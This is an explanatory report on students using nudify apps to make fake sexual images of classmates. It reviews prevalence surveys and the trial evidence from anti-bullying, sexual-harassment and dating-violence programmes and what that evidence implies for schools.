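# What school bullying intervention trials imply for AI-made sexual images of students

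## How students make and share fake sexual images, and how to read a school trial

An AI-made sexual image, or fake nude, is a sexual image of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Convincing fakes used to take time and skill to make, but nudify apps, which turn clothed photographs into fake nudes, require neither. Since 2023, students in many countries have used these apps on their classmates. This is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share real or fake sexual images of someone without their consent. If the person shown is under 18, US federal law also treats the image as child sexual abuse material, regardless of the maker's age.

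Nobody appears to have completed a trial testing whether a school programme reduces this abuse. Schools have to reason from trials on bullying, sexual harassment and dating violence (physical, sexual or emotional abuse between young people who are or were in a relationship), and from studies of phone restrictions. Those results may not transfer, meaning that an effect found for one behaviour, age group or setting may not hold for another. Transfer may also differ between stages of an incident, because a lesson that stops a boy from making an image may not stop other students from forwarding one.

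### The stages of an incident

An incident usually starts with an ordinary photograph. Burgess, who investigated school cases for the magazine WIRED, describes boys saving pictures from Instagram and Snapchat of girls they know. In October 2023, male students at Westfield High School in New Jersey took the faces of more than 30 classmates from social media, according to *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey report by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media. Because no real nude is needed, the familiar warning against sending nudes does not protect these girls. Some teenagers post less instead. Two-thirds of those surveyed worried about appearing in a fake nude, and 14% of those who worried had stopped posting pictures of themselves. The radio station WCBM, in its account of the WIRED investigation, noted that some schools have changed their rules on sharing student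 photographs.

Making the image takes minutes. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse online, includes 24 young people who admitted making a fake nude of someone else. Of these, 71% had come across the tools on social media and 53% through a search engine, and their motives included curiosity, revenge and dares. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but teenagers interviewed by Common Sense Media also described the tools as easy to access. A student can make the image alone and away from school, so teachers have nothing to notice at this stage.

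*More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025) reports that more than half of the people in Thorn's survey who had made such images shared them with friends or people at their school, while 27% kept them to themselves. If the maker never shares the image, the victim may never learn of it. For *In Deep Trouble*, Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2024) asked American students and teachers who knew of a case how the image had been shared. The most common answer was social media; others were text messages, chat platforms, email and showing it to someone in person on a screen.

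More people forward these images than make them. In the Thorn survey, 7% of respondents personally knew someone who had made a fake nude of a minor, and 10% knew someone who had passed one on. Common Sense Media found a wider gap for AI sexual content of every kind, with 13% of teenagers knowing someone who had made it and 22% knowing someone who had shared it. Those who had shared such content, or knew someone who had, most often named disappearing social media posts (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%) as the places it was shared, all of which are hard for adults to see. A school cannot recall copies once they have spread beyond the first group of friends. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires social media companies to remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request (Education Week, 2026), but an image can spread widely through a school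 in that time.

Adults tend to find out late. Students report more cases than teachers do, and Laird and colleagues suggest that some incidents never reach anyone in authority. Only 34% of the students they surveyed thought their school did a good job of catching those who share fake nudes. Among students who had heard of a case, one in ten said the school never caught the sharer. Victims do not reliably tell the school either. Of the 82 victims in Thorn's sample, 23% had reported the person to a school authority.

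The school's response is the last stage, and it can fail the victims. When fake nudes spread through a Louisiana middle school in the autumn of 2025, the school expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making them, according to Hollingsworth's *AP report* (2026). The authorities later charged two boys. Westfield suspended one boy, and the girls continued to attend classes with the boys who had made the images. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* describes an Iowa student, one of about 50 classmates whom boys had targeted, who found the boys' glances in the hallways so disturbing that she eventually moved to online schooling. Schools therefore have to decide whether to keep the students involved apart, as well as how to punish those responsible, and most staff have had little guidance on either. In the summer of 2025, only 21% of US teachers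 said that their school or district had given them a procedure for fake nudes, according to *Hand in Hand*, a Center for Democracy & Technology survey. More than a year later, many educators still knew little about the risk, according to a newer survey reported in Banerji's *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (2026).

### How many students

Published figures run from 1% to 15%, mostly because the researchers asked about different things. All the surveys below are American.

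| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20, September–October 2024 | Someone has made a fake nude of the respondent | 6% |
| Thorn | The same | Respondent personally knows someone who became a target while under 18 | 13% |
| Thorn | The same | Respondent has made a fake nude of someone else | 2% (1% of ages 13–17) |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Respondent has made AI sexual content of any subject | 8% |
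| Common Sense Media | The 44% of that sample who had seen AI sexual content | Respondent has seen such content showing themselves | 11% |
| Laird and colleagues | Public high-school students, July–August 2024 | Respondent heard, in the past school year, of a shared fake nude of someone connected with the school | 15% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 1,030 students in grades 9–12, June–August 2025 | The same, one school year later | 12% |

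The best estimate is that about one American teenager in twenty has been a victim. Thorn asked teenagers directly and found 6%. The Common Sense Media figures imply about 5% of all teenagers (11% of 44%). However, the two surveys measure slightly different things. Thorn did not limit its question to classmates, so its figure also counts images that strangers faked to blackmail a child. The Common Sense Media figure can include pictures that teenagers made of themselves. Neither survey can count victims who do not know that someone has made a fake image of them.

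Thorn's survey data differ from the news coverage, in which nearly all the victims are girls. Among respondents aged 13 to 17, 7% of boys and 5% of girls said that someone had made a fake nude of them. Among boys aged 13 and 14 the share was 10%, but that is only about 15 of 146 boys, and Thorn says the finding needs further study. It may be noise, or it may mean that boys are victims of something the press rarely covers, which a trial that measured victimisation only among girls would miss.

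The two surveys measured different things, so the gap between 2% and 8% for makers is probably not a fourfold rise in a year. Common Sense Media counted AI sexual content depicting anyone, including fictional characters, celebrities and the respondents themselves, and its definition included pictures of people in revealing clothing. Thorn asked about fake nudes of someone else. Even Thorn's 2% is broader than the school problem, because only about a third of the 24 makers said they had depicted a minor. Both figures also depend on teenagers admitting what they did. Thorn recruited respondents under 18 through their parents or other caregivers, which probably made them less willing to admit it. Fowler reports that the lead researcher on the Common Sense Media survey thinks it may understate the behaviour, and that teenagers in focus groups found the numbers about right or too low.

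A single notorious incident can lead every student in a large high school to say they have heard of a case, so the share who have heard of one doesn't show how many have been victims. The fall from 15% to 12% between the two school years is weak evidence of a real decline, because the later figure alone has a sampling error of about two points either way. Over the same year, the share of parents who had heard of a case at their child's school rose from 7% to 10%, while the share of teachers fell from 11% to 8%. Some published percentages are much larger. For example, K-12 Dive reports 36% of students from the 2025 survey, but that figure covers deepfakes (convincing AI fakes) of every kind, including some harmless jokes.

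Counts of known cases are far smaller. WIRED and the publication Indicator searched press reports, and Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* puts the total at 88 incidents in 28 countries. WIRED's article gives nearly 90 schools and at least 600 students. Nearly 30 of the cases were in North America and more than 20 in Europe, according to WCBM. These are minimum figures, since many of the press reports give no number of victims and most incidents presumably never reach the press. If 12% of American high-school students heard of a case in a single year, the nearly 30 cases reported in North America over about three years can only be a small fraction of the total. Indicator also cites a UNICEF estimate of as many as 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries, which includes images made by people of any age, not only by schoolmates.

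### How to read a trial

Most of the strong evidence on bullying and harassment comes from cluster randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign whole schools or classes, rather than individual students, to a programme or a comparison group. They do this partly because a whole-school programme changes rules, staff practice, lessons and school climate together, so schools can't give it to some students and withhold it from others. Students in the same school also talk to each other, so a comparison group there would pick up some of the programme. With enough schools, random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

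Randomizing whole schools yields less information than randomizing the same number of students individually. Students in one school resemble each other, so another student from the same school adds less information than one from a new school. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between schools rather than between students within a school. If it is 0.02 and each school supplies 100 students, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02, or about 3. Twenty schools with 2,000 students in total then provide roughly as much information as 670 unrelated students. The correlation could well be higher for fake nudes than for everyday bullying, because one incident can affect many students in one school and none in the next.

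Trials measure perpetration (doing the harmful act) separately from victimisation (being subjected to it). For most bullying the two tend to rise and fall together, but with fake nudes a small change in the number of perpetrators can mean a large change in the number of victims. In one Iowa case that WCBM describes, the authorities charged four boys over images of 44 girls, so a programme that had changed those four boys' minds would have spared all 44 girls. Self-reports can also mislead. A student who learns in class that a fake nude is abuse may afterwards report an incident she would earlier have dismissed, which makes victimisation appear to rise in the schools that ran the programme.

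Researchers often report the result as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, where 1 means no difference. Odds are not percentages, and reading them as percentages inflates the effect. Suppose that 20% of students bully others and that a programme has an odds ratio of 1.24 in its favour:

- The starting odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
- The programme divides them by 1.24, which gives about 0.20.
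- Odds of 0.2016, to keep the decimals, correspond to a share of 0.2016 ÷ 1.2016, or about 16.8%.

The share of bullies falls by 3.2 percentage points, from 200 students to 168 in a school of 1,000. That is a relative fall of about 16%, though an odds ratio of 1.24 could be misread as a 24% fall. Some papers report the same result inverted, as 0.81, so readers need to check the direction every time. For rare acts, the same odds ratio gives a slightly larger relative fall but a very small absolute one. If 2% of students made fake nudes and the same odds ratio applied to them, which no one has shown, the number in that school would drop from 20 to about 16.

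When the outcome is a score rather than a yes or no, trials usually report the effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. An effect of 0.12 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55 to get the SD effect, so an odds ratio of 1.24 is about 0.12 SD. Either estimate should come with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes an odds ratio of 1, or an SD effect of 0, the trial has not ruled out that the programme had no effect.

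Researchers seldom test phone rules in randomised trials, because governments and head teachers introduce them when they choose. Instead, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in schools that adopt a policy with the change in schools that do not. If bullying falls from 20% to 16% in schools that ban phones and from 19% to 17% in the others, the estimated effect is the extra fall of two percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. A school that bans phones straight after its worst year breaks that assumption, because the following year would probably have been better anyway.

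### Four views on what schools should do

Some people would build on whole-school anti-bullying work. They see a fake nude as a new way of humiliating a classmate, and they point out that schools already have tested programmes against the old ways. Others see it primarily as sexual abuse and would rather adapt programmes on sexual harassment and dating violence. These programmes address consent directly, and some include bystander training, which teaches witnesses to interrupt abuse, support the victim or tell an adult.

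Advocates of phone restrictions favour the bell-to-bell ban, which bars phones for the whole school day, including breaks. It could plausibly stop students from first showing an image at lunch or forwarding it afterwards, but not from making one at home in the evening. People who hold the fourth view doubt that lessons or phone pouches will do much while students can easily find the apps online. They look instead to school discipline, criminal law and action against the companies that make and distribute the apps. Experts cited by Education Week argue that punishing perpetrators has already received more emphasis than prevention and victims' needs.

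## The case for whole-school anti-bullying programmes

Supporters of using anti-bullying programmes against AI-made sexual images argue that a student who humiliates a classmate usually wants other students to see it. The perpetrator gains standing if they laugh, pass it on or look away, but not if they side with the victim. Adults matter too, because students quickly learn which acts teachers will stop and which they will ignore. On this view, the same approval and inattention encourage name-calling, shoving and sharing a fake nude in a group chat. A school that removes them should see less of every kind of abuse, including kinds that nobody had thought of when the programme began.

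That last claim has the least evidence behind it, though it is attractive because apps change faster than lesson plans. The trials measured ordinary bullying, which *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) defines as repeated and intentional aggression against someone with less power. There is some support for extending the tr” results to fake nudes, because many makers in Thorn's survey sought an audience among friends or people at their school. The argument is much weaker for students who make an image and keep it to themselves.

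### How three of the programmes work

The Olweus Bullying Prevention Program is the oldest of the three. The psychologist Dan Olweus developed it in Norway in the 1980s, after suicides of young boys were attributed to bullying. A school begins by surveying its students and holding a one-day conference for staff, students and parents. A coordinating group then runs the programme. More adults supervise breaks and lunchtimes, each class draws up its own rules against bullying, and students discuss problems in class meetings and role-play responses. When staff find a case of bullying, they talk to the bully and the bully's parents and impose a sanction that must be neither hostile nor physical. They also support the victim, teach them to be more assertive, and encourage students who were not involved to help. The programme takes about 18 months to set up, after which the school can maintain it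 with fewer resources.

KiVa is a Finnish programme whose name is short for the Finnish words for "against bullying". According to *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024), it is based on research showing that bystanders help to keep bullying going when they assist the bully or cheer. In the British version, each class has ten 90-minute lessons over the school year, each usually split in two. Pupils can play accompanying online games, and staff on break duty wear high-visibility vests so that pupils notice them. A trained team of two or three staff holds scripted talks with the children involved in confirmed cases, then meets them again a week or two later to check that things have improved. In the Finnish version, the class teacher also asks two to four kind and popular classmates to support the victim. Half of the Finnish school teams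 told bullies plainly that what they had done was wrong and had to stop, while the other half avoided blame and asked the bullies what they could do to help.

Learning Together, which British researchers designed for secondary schools, gives students a say in school rules. As *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories* describes it, each school surveys its students about aggression, their relationships and how connected they feel to the school. With help from an outside facilitator, an action group of staff and students reviews the answers, revises the school's rules and policies, and picks further measures to suit the school. In the pilot version, the group had at least six students and six staff and met about once every half-term. Students also had 5 to 10 hours of lessons on social and emotional skills.

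Staff in Learning Together schools train in restorative practice, in which the victim explains the harm and the perpetrator acknowledges it and makes amends (*Public engagement, evidence review and survey to adapt a whole-school intervention*). Most restorative practice is low-key, such as "circle time", when a class talks together about feelings and relationships before a conflict starts. For serious incidents, staff hold a formal conference with the students and their parents. The programme is based on the theory that teenagers behave in healthier and less risky ways when they engage with their lessons and feel connected to the school (*Staff motivation and schools' capacities to sustain an intervention to prevent bullying*, 2025).

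Extra staff in the playground will not see a boy making a fake nude at home. The programmes' procedures for handling cases are probably more useful. Few American teachers have a procedure to follow for fake nudes, whereas a school that runs KiVa already has staff whose job is to take a report, talk to everyone involved and follow up. The formal conference is harder to apply to these cases, because a girl may not want to sit in a room with the boy who made an image of her, and a school would have to let her refuse.

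### What 100 evaluations found

The Campbell Collaboration, an international network that reviews research on social programmes, published its first review of anti-bullying programmes in 2009. Gaffney and colleagues updated it in 2021, searching for studies up to the end of 2016 and including 100 evaluations. On average, the programmes reduced perpetration by about 18–19% and victimisation by about 15–16%. The odds ratios were 1.31 for perpetration and 1.24 for victimisation, where values above 1 mean less bullying.

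The results behind these averages vary a lot, partly because of the evaluation's design, the country, and who did the evaluating.

| Evaluations in the 2021 review | Perpetration: odds ratio (95% interval) | Victimisation: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.24 (1.12–1.38) | 1.20 (1.08–1.34) |
| Before-and-after studies with a comparison group | 1.18 (1.04–1.35) | 1.23 (1.09–1.39) |
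| Age-cohort studies | 1.47 (1.39–1.56) | 1.30 (1.23–1.38) |
| Norway | 1.66 (1.44–1.92) | 1.55 (1.33–1.81) |
| Italy | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) | 1.59 (1.31–1.93) |
| Finland | 1.16 (0.99–1.35) | 1.18 (1.00–1.39) |
| United States | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) | 1.11 (1.00–1.23) |
| United Kingdom | 1.03 (0.81–1.31) | 1.06 (0.83–1.35) |
| Canada | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) | 1.02 (0.79–1.30) |
| Evaluator had developed the programme or evaluated it before | 1.33 (1.23–1.44) | 1.32 (1.23–1.42) |
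| Evaluator had no such link | 1.12 (0.99–1.28) | 1.13 (1.00–1.29) |

Age-cohort studies find the largest effects but are the least trustworthy. They compare, for example, this year's sixth-graders, who have had the programme, with the previous year's sixth-graders in the same schools, who had not. Without an outside comparison group, anything else that reduces bullying between the two years, such as a national campaign or a few news stories about a suicide, looks like an effect of the programme. Olweus introduced this design to evaluate his own programme, and later evaluations of the same programme with other designs found smaller effects.

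The randomised trials still show a benefit, but its size depends on how one averages them. The method behind the figures in the table gives small trials almost as much weight as large ones. When Gaffney and colleagues gave the larger trials more weight, the odds ratio for victimisation in randomised trials fell from 1.20 to 1.12. In a school of 1,000 students with 200 victims, this would mean 183 victims after the programme rather than 172. Another meta-analysis, limited to rigorous randomised trials, found an effect on victimisation of only 0.09 standard deviations, according to *Effects of ACT Out! Social Issue Theater on Social-Emotional Competence and Bullying*. That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.18. It is therefore reasonable to expect the number of victims to fall by about a tenth, and the headline figure of 15–16% is somewhat generous.

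There are other reasons to adjust the average effect downward. The 12 unpublished dissertations in Gaffney and colleagues' review found almost no effect, with average odds ratios of 1.04 for perpetration and 1.07 for victimisation. This could reflect publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished, although Gaffney and colleagues checked for it and judged it unlikely. Students writing dissertations may also have run weaker programmes. Evaluations new to the 2021 review found a smaller effect on perpetration than those already in the 2009 review (1.18 against 1.41), although the 2021 review's discussion states the reverse. The effect on victimisation did not decline. Most studies also rely on students' self-reports, so a programme that teaches students to be ashamed of bullying could reduce the number who admit to it without changing what they do.

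Roughly three-quarters of the variation in results comes from differences between programmes and schools rather than chance. So a head teacher deciding whether to buy a programme learns more from large trials of that programme, ideally in similar schools, than from the overall average.

### The large trials

| Trial | Schools | Victimisation: odds ratio (95% interval) | Perpetration: odds ratio (95% interval) |
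|---|---|---|---|
| KiVa, Finland, grades 4–6 | 78 | 1.27 (1.16–1.40) | 1.10 (1.00–1.21) |
| KiVa, Finland, grades 2–3 | 73, shared with grades 8–9 | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) | 1.17 (1.02–1.33) |
| KiVa, Finland, grades 8–9 | 73, shared with grades 2–3 | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| KiVa, UK, ages 7–11 | 118 | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) | No clear difference |
| Learning Together, England, ages 11–12 at the start | 40 | About 1.16, converted from 0.08 SD | No clear difference in aggression |

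Figures above 1 again mean less bullying, although Bowes and colleagues published theirs the other way up, as 0.87.

The first Finnish trial ran during the 2007–08 school year with 8,166 students in grades 4 to 6, roughly ages 10 to 12. Students rated how often others had bullied them on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (several times a week). The average fell from 0.74 to 0.49 in the KiVa schools and from 0.78 to 0.66 in the comparison schools. Victimisation often falls during a school year without any programme, so the effect has to be judged against the comparison schools. When researchers asked classmates who the victims were, victimisation fell by about a fifth in the KiVa schools and did not change in the comparison schools, so the result was not just due to victims reporting less. Finland then offered the programme nationally. A non-randomised study of 888 schools found an odds ratio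 of 1.21 for victimisation in the programme's favour, which is a good result given that its designers were no longer running it school by school.

In the largest randomised trial of KiVa so far, Bowes and colleagues assigned 118 primary schools in Wales and England to KiVa or to their usual practice, and 11,111 pupils answered the first questionnaire in 2021. A year later, the share of pupils who were victims had fallen from 20.3% to 17.7% in the KiVa schools and from 21.6% to 20.7% in the others. The fall was 1.7 percentage points larger in the KiVa schools, equivalent to 17 pupils in a school of 1,000. The researchers say it is unclear whether a school would find a reduction of this size meaningful. But KiVa is cheap, costing about £21 more per pupil than usual practice in the first year and less than £2 more after that.

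Perpetration did not clearly change in the UK trial, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in victims. The same bullies may have picked on fewer classmates, or children may be too reluctant to admit to bullying for a questionnaire to detect a change. Teachers in the KiVa schools also reported fewer problems between pupils, which lends some support to the children's answers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes tested.

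Bowes and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect was smaller in the UK than in Finland. The pandemic disrupted training and lessons. The follow-up came before schools had finished a full year of the programme, and a Dutch trial had found larger effects after two years than after one. The comparison schools were also already doing something about bullying, because UK law requires every school to have an anti-bullying policy. The size of the gap between the two countries also depends on the calculation. Bowes and colleagues compare their 13% reduction in the odds of victimisation with a 30% reduction in Finland, but the Campbell review's figure for the same Finnish trial works out at 21%.

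Learning Together is the most relevant programme here because its students were nearly old enough to be making fake nudes when the trial began, and old enough by the end. The trial, called INCLUSIVE, ran from 2014 to 2017 in 40 state secondary schools in south-east England, with 20 in each group. *Initiating change locally in bullying and aggression through the school environment (INCLUSIVE)* reports 6,667 students at baseline, all finishing their first year of secondary school. At that point, 32% said they had been bullied in the past few months. Outside facilitators helped the schools for two years, and the schools continued without them in the third.

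Bonell and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in 2018. After three years, victimisation was 0.08 SD lower in the Learning Together schools, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. There was no clear difference in the other main outcome, students' own aggressive behaviour. The victimisation estimate is nearly the same as that of the UK KiVa trial, which tested a different programme in a different age group. This agreement makes both estimates more believable and suggests that British schools should expect a small effect.

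*Broader impacts of an intervention to transform school environments on student behaviour*, a later analysis of the trial data, reports less truancy, vaping and online bullying, fewer students in disciplinary procedures, and less aggression on additional measures. This is the best available evidence that changing a school changes many behaviours at once. However, the researchers chose these analyses after the trial had ended, and anyone who examines enough outcomes will find some that differ by chance. A trial that named these outcomes in advance would be much more convincing.

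### Older students, other countries and independent evaluators

Most of the evidence concerns children younger than the students who make fake nudes. The KiVa results for grades 8 and 9, roughly ages 14 and 15, are discouraging. The share of victims fell from 9% to 7% over the year in the KiVa schools and from 10% to 7% in the comparison schools. About 10,000 students answered, enough to detect an effect as large as the one in grades 4 to 6. The weak results are partly because fewer teenagers report being victims, so a programme has less to reduce. The students who are still victims at 15 may also be in situations that lessons and class rules do not affect.

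One set of results from Oslo schools using the Olweus programme suggests that victimisation falls more slowly among older students. In grades 4 to 7, it had fallen from 14% to 9.8% by the first follow-up. In grades 8 to 10, it had barely changed by then, from 7.1% to 6.8%, but by the second follow-up it was 5.2%, about a quarter below its starting level. This was an age-cohort study, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Learning Together shows a similar pattern. Its small pilot, which lasted one school year, found no effect on victimisation (an odds ratio of 1.00), and the benefit appeared only in the three-year trial.

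Results from other studies vary. In Cyprus, a programme called ViSC made little difference in seventh grade, but eighth graders who had it ended up reporting more bullying and victimisation than the comparison group. An English programme in Sheffield cut the share of bullies more in secondary schools (from 6.2% to 4.3%) than in primary schools (from 10% to 8.4%). *What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?* describes an earlier review of 16 evaluations, in which three programmes produced small benefits for students aged 15 and over but five had mixed results, including some harm. On balance, effects in secondary schools are probably smaller and slower to appear, so a high school that adopts a programme in response to an incident should not expect much change within the first school year.

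Programmes also tend to work less well outside their country of origin, though KiVa has done better than most. Odds ratios for victimisation ranged from 1.44 to 2.89 in the five Norwegian evaluations of the Olweus programme and from 0.83 to 1.22 in the seven American ones. (The review's summary table appears to have swapped the two countries' averages.) Differences in study design do not fully explain this gap. The largest American evaluation, with nearly 71,000 students in 210 schools, used an age-cohort design, as most of the Norwegian ones did, and its odds ratio was 1.19 for victimisation, though a better 1.50 for perpetration. The gap is wider for ViSC, whose odds ratio for victimisation was 3.73 in a randomised trial in Vienna, where researchers had developed it, but averaged 1.00 across five evaluations in four countries.

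KiVa reduced victimisation in randomised trials in Italy, the Netherlands and the UK. In Italy it worked at least as well in the first year of middle school (odds ratio 1.67) as in primary school (1.60). The exception is a Welsh trial, which found no effect (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2020, *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK*). *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* reports that this trial had 22 schools and 3,214 pupils. With 11 schools in each group, it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one that Bowes and colleagues later found with 118 schools.

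Evaluators who had developed the programme, or had evaluated it before, found effects more than twice as large as other evaluators did, measured by how far the odds ratio lies above 1. For the other evaluators, the confidence intervals just include no effect. Developers may train teachers better and notice sooner when a school is not delivering the programme properly, in which case their results show what the programme can do at its best. Or they may unintentionally make choices in the analysis that favour their own work. The review cannot separate these explanations, but the implication for schools is similar, because a school that buys a programme will not normally have its developer on site. The same concern applies to Learning Together, since the team that tested it had also developed it, although the facilitators were independent.

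### Which parts of the programmes matter

Whole-school programmes combine many components, so a trial of the whole programme cannot show which ones a school should keep. Reviewers have tried to work this out by comparing evaluations of programmes with and without a given component. In the 2009 Campbell review, Farrington and Ttofi found better results where programmes held meetings for parents, used firm discipline and improved playground supervision. More intensive programmes also did better. But work with peers, which included formal roles such as peer mediation and mentoring, was associated with more victimisation.

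That finding caused some alarm, because enlisting students is central to KiVa and to much else that schools do. The finding is a correlation across a few dozen studies, and programmes that used peer mediators will have differed from the others in many ways. Students who hear more about bullying may also report more of it. Still, peer mediation could plausibly cause harm. A 13-year-old mediator may not know how to handle a popular bully, and the attempt may leave the victim feeling more exposed.

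*What works in anti-bullying programs?* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) analysed the 100 newer and older evaluations and, unlike the earlier analysis, linked peer involvement to better results. It distinguished informal involvement, such as group discussion in class, from formal peer roles. Programmes with informal involvement had larger reductions in both perpetration and victimisation, as did programmes that gave information to parents. Programmes with a whole-school approach, anti-bullying policies, classroom rules or work with victims also had larger reductions in perpetration. The later result does not quite overturn the earlier one, because the two analyses grouped peer activities differently. Together they suggest that schools can safely have students talk about bullying in class, but should be more careful about making students responsible for stopping it. How well bystander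 training works is a separate question.

NoTrap!, an Italian programme, shows how much the details of a programme matter. It trains high-school volunteers to moderate an online forum about bullying and run workshops for their classmates. In its first evaluation, in 2009–10, bullying rose relative to the comparison group, with an odds ratio of 0.55 (values above 1 favour the programme). The developers then gave teachers a larger role, put more emphasis on supporting victims and involving bystanders, and later standardised what the volunteers did in class. The next three evaluations found odds ratios between 1.61 and 2.11 for perpetration and between 1.77 and 2.31 for victimisation. None of these studies was randomised and the developers ran all of them, so the size of the improvement is doubtful. But they are among the few encouraging results with students of 14 and over, and they fit the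 idea that peer work goes better when adults stay closely involved.

How thoroughly a school carries out a programme also seems to matter. In the UK trial, schools that taught more of the KiVa lessons saw larger reductions in victimisation. Before KiVa, Finnish researchers evaluated another programme and grouped schools by how fully they had carried it out. The share of fourth-graders who were victims fell from 14% before the programme to 10% in the schools that did less and 6% in those that did more. Well-run schools probably find it easier to deliver a programme and to keep bullying down, so part of that difference would have existed anyway.

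In the Campbell review, Gaffney and colleagues also compared programmes by how narrowly they focused on bullying. Programmes aimed almost entirely at bullying had average odds ratios of about 1.3 for both perpetration and victimisation. Broad programmes that tried to improve many behaviours at once, including bullying, had averages of 1.00 and 1.01. The averages for broad programmes come from only five results for perpetration and nine for victimisation, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is some evidence against the hope that a better school climate will reduce every form of abuse, whether or not anyone mentions it. A school that wants its anti-bullying programme to address fake nudes should probably name them in its rules, its lessons and the script that staff follow when a student reports one.

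## The case for programmes on sexual harassment and dating violence

People who regard fake nudes mainly as sexual abuse doubt that covering them in an anti-bullying programme is enough. A boy who makes a fake nude of a popular girl may not think of himself as a bully. He may think that girls' bodies are there for boys to rate, or that he does not need her consent because the picture is not real. Lessons on kindness and class rules against bullying do not address those beliefs, whereas programmes on sexual harassment and dating violence directly address consent, gender norms and personal boundaries.

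Girls suffer more sexual harassment than boys, but many boys suffer it too. *Sexual harassment exposure among junior high school students in Norway* reports on a 2021 survey of 83,297 students, 32.6% of whom had experienced sexual harassment in the past year. The odds were 1.90 times as high for girls as for boys. If the sample was evenly split between girls and boys, that is roughly 40% of girls and 26% of boys. Thorn's survey found no such gap for fake nudes, so a school that adapts one of these programmes shouldn't assume that every victim is a girl.

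Trials of these programmes also measure behaviour closer to abuse with AI-made sexual images than most bullying trials do. One trial's list of harassing acts included showing or passing on sexual pictures of the student. But the researchers combined that item with sexual jokes, rumours, touching and other acts, so their results cannot show whether picture sharing changed.

### Shifting Boundaries in New York

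Shifting Boundaries is an American programme for middle schools that consists of lessons and measures for the whole building. Schools can use either part alone. The six lessons take 6 to 10 weeks and cover gender roles, healthy relationships, how to set and communicate boundaries, what bystanders can do, the consequences for perpetrators, and the law. Practical exercises include having students measure how much personal space they need and mark on a map of the school where they feel safe and unsafe.

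The building measures run for the same number of weeks. Schools send teachers or security staff to the "hot spots" that students have marked as unsafe. Posters define harassment and encourage students to report it. Schools also introduce a Respecting Boundaries Agreement, which works as a temporary restraining order between students inside the school.

Taylor, Stein and two colleagues tested both parts in 30 public middle schools in New York City during the 2009–10 school year. The trial included 2,655 students in 117 sixth- and seventh-grade classes. The researchers randomly assigned six schools to the lessons, eight to the building measures, seven to both and nine to neither. Students filled in questionnaires before the programme, straight after it and about six months later, when 82% responded.

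The lessons alone did not reduce harassment or violence. The table shows the other two groups' results after six months, compared with the schools that had neither part. Figures below 1 mean less abuse, unlike in the tables on bullying. A rate ratio is the average number of incidents in one group divided by the average in another.

| Outcome after six months | Building measures only | Building measures and lessons |
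|---|---|---|
| Share of students who had experienced harassment | Odds ratio 2.07 (more) | No clear difference |
| How often students experienced harassment | Rate ratio 0.70 | Rate ratio 0.74 |
| Share of students who had harassed someone | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How often students harassed others | Rate ratio 0.66 | No clear difference |
| Share who had experienced sexual violence from a peer | Odds ratio 0.66 | Odds ratio 0.66 |
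| Share who had committed sexual violence against a peer | Odds ratio 0.53 | Odds ratio 0.52 |
| Share who had experienced sexual violence from a dating partner | Odds ratio 0.50 | No clear difference |
| Share who had committed sexual violence against a dating partner | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Stein and Taylor (2022), in *Summary of Shifting Boundaries and Evaluation Evidence on its Effectiveness*, count 28 statistically significant results in the programme's favour across all outcomes. Of these, 17 came from schools with building measures only, 11 from schools with both building measures and lessons, and none from schools with lessons only. The count is less impressive than it looks because many of the outcomes overlap and the summary does not give the number of tests. For sexual harassment, they count five significant results, of which only three were favourable.

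The most awkward result, in the first row, is that students in the schools with building measures only had about twice the odds of reporting any harassment as students in the comparison schools, even though the total amount of harassment was about 30% lower. The researchers think the programme may have taught students to recognise harassment, so that more of them reported at least one incident while the number of incidents fell.

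This explanation is plausible, but if awareness raised reporting, the share should have risen most in the schools that had lessons as well as posters, and those schools showed no clear rise. The questionnaire also asked about specific acts, such as sexual comments or touching, rather than whether students felt harassed, so a change in how students defined harassment would have affected their answers less. Chance may be a better explanation, because each group had few schools and the researchers tested many outcomes. The statistical method they used to allow for clustering also tends to overstate certainty when there are only a few dozen schools, though these statistical doubts apply equally to the good results.

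CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates programmes, reviewed the trial again in March 2021, this time comparing only the schools that had both parts with those that had neither. It kept the programme's rating of "Promising" because students in the combined group experienced harassment less often and were involved in less peer violence. However, it found no significant effect on how often students harassed others. This is compatible with the 34% fall in the table, which came from the schools with building measures only. The difference is more likely to reflect imprecise estimates, with only seven or eight schools per group, than lessons cancelling the benefit of the building measures.

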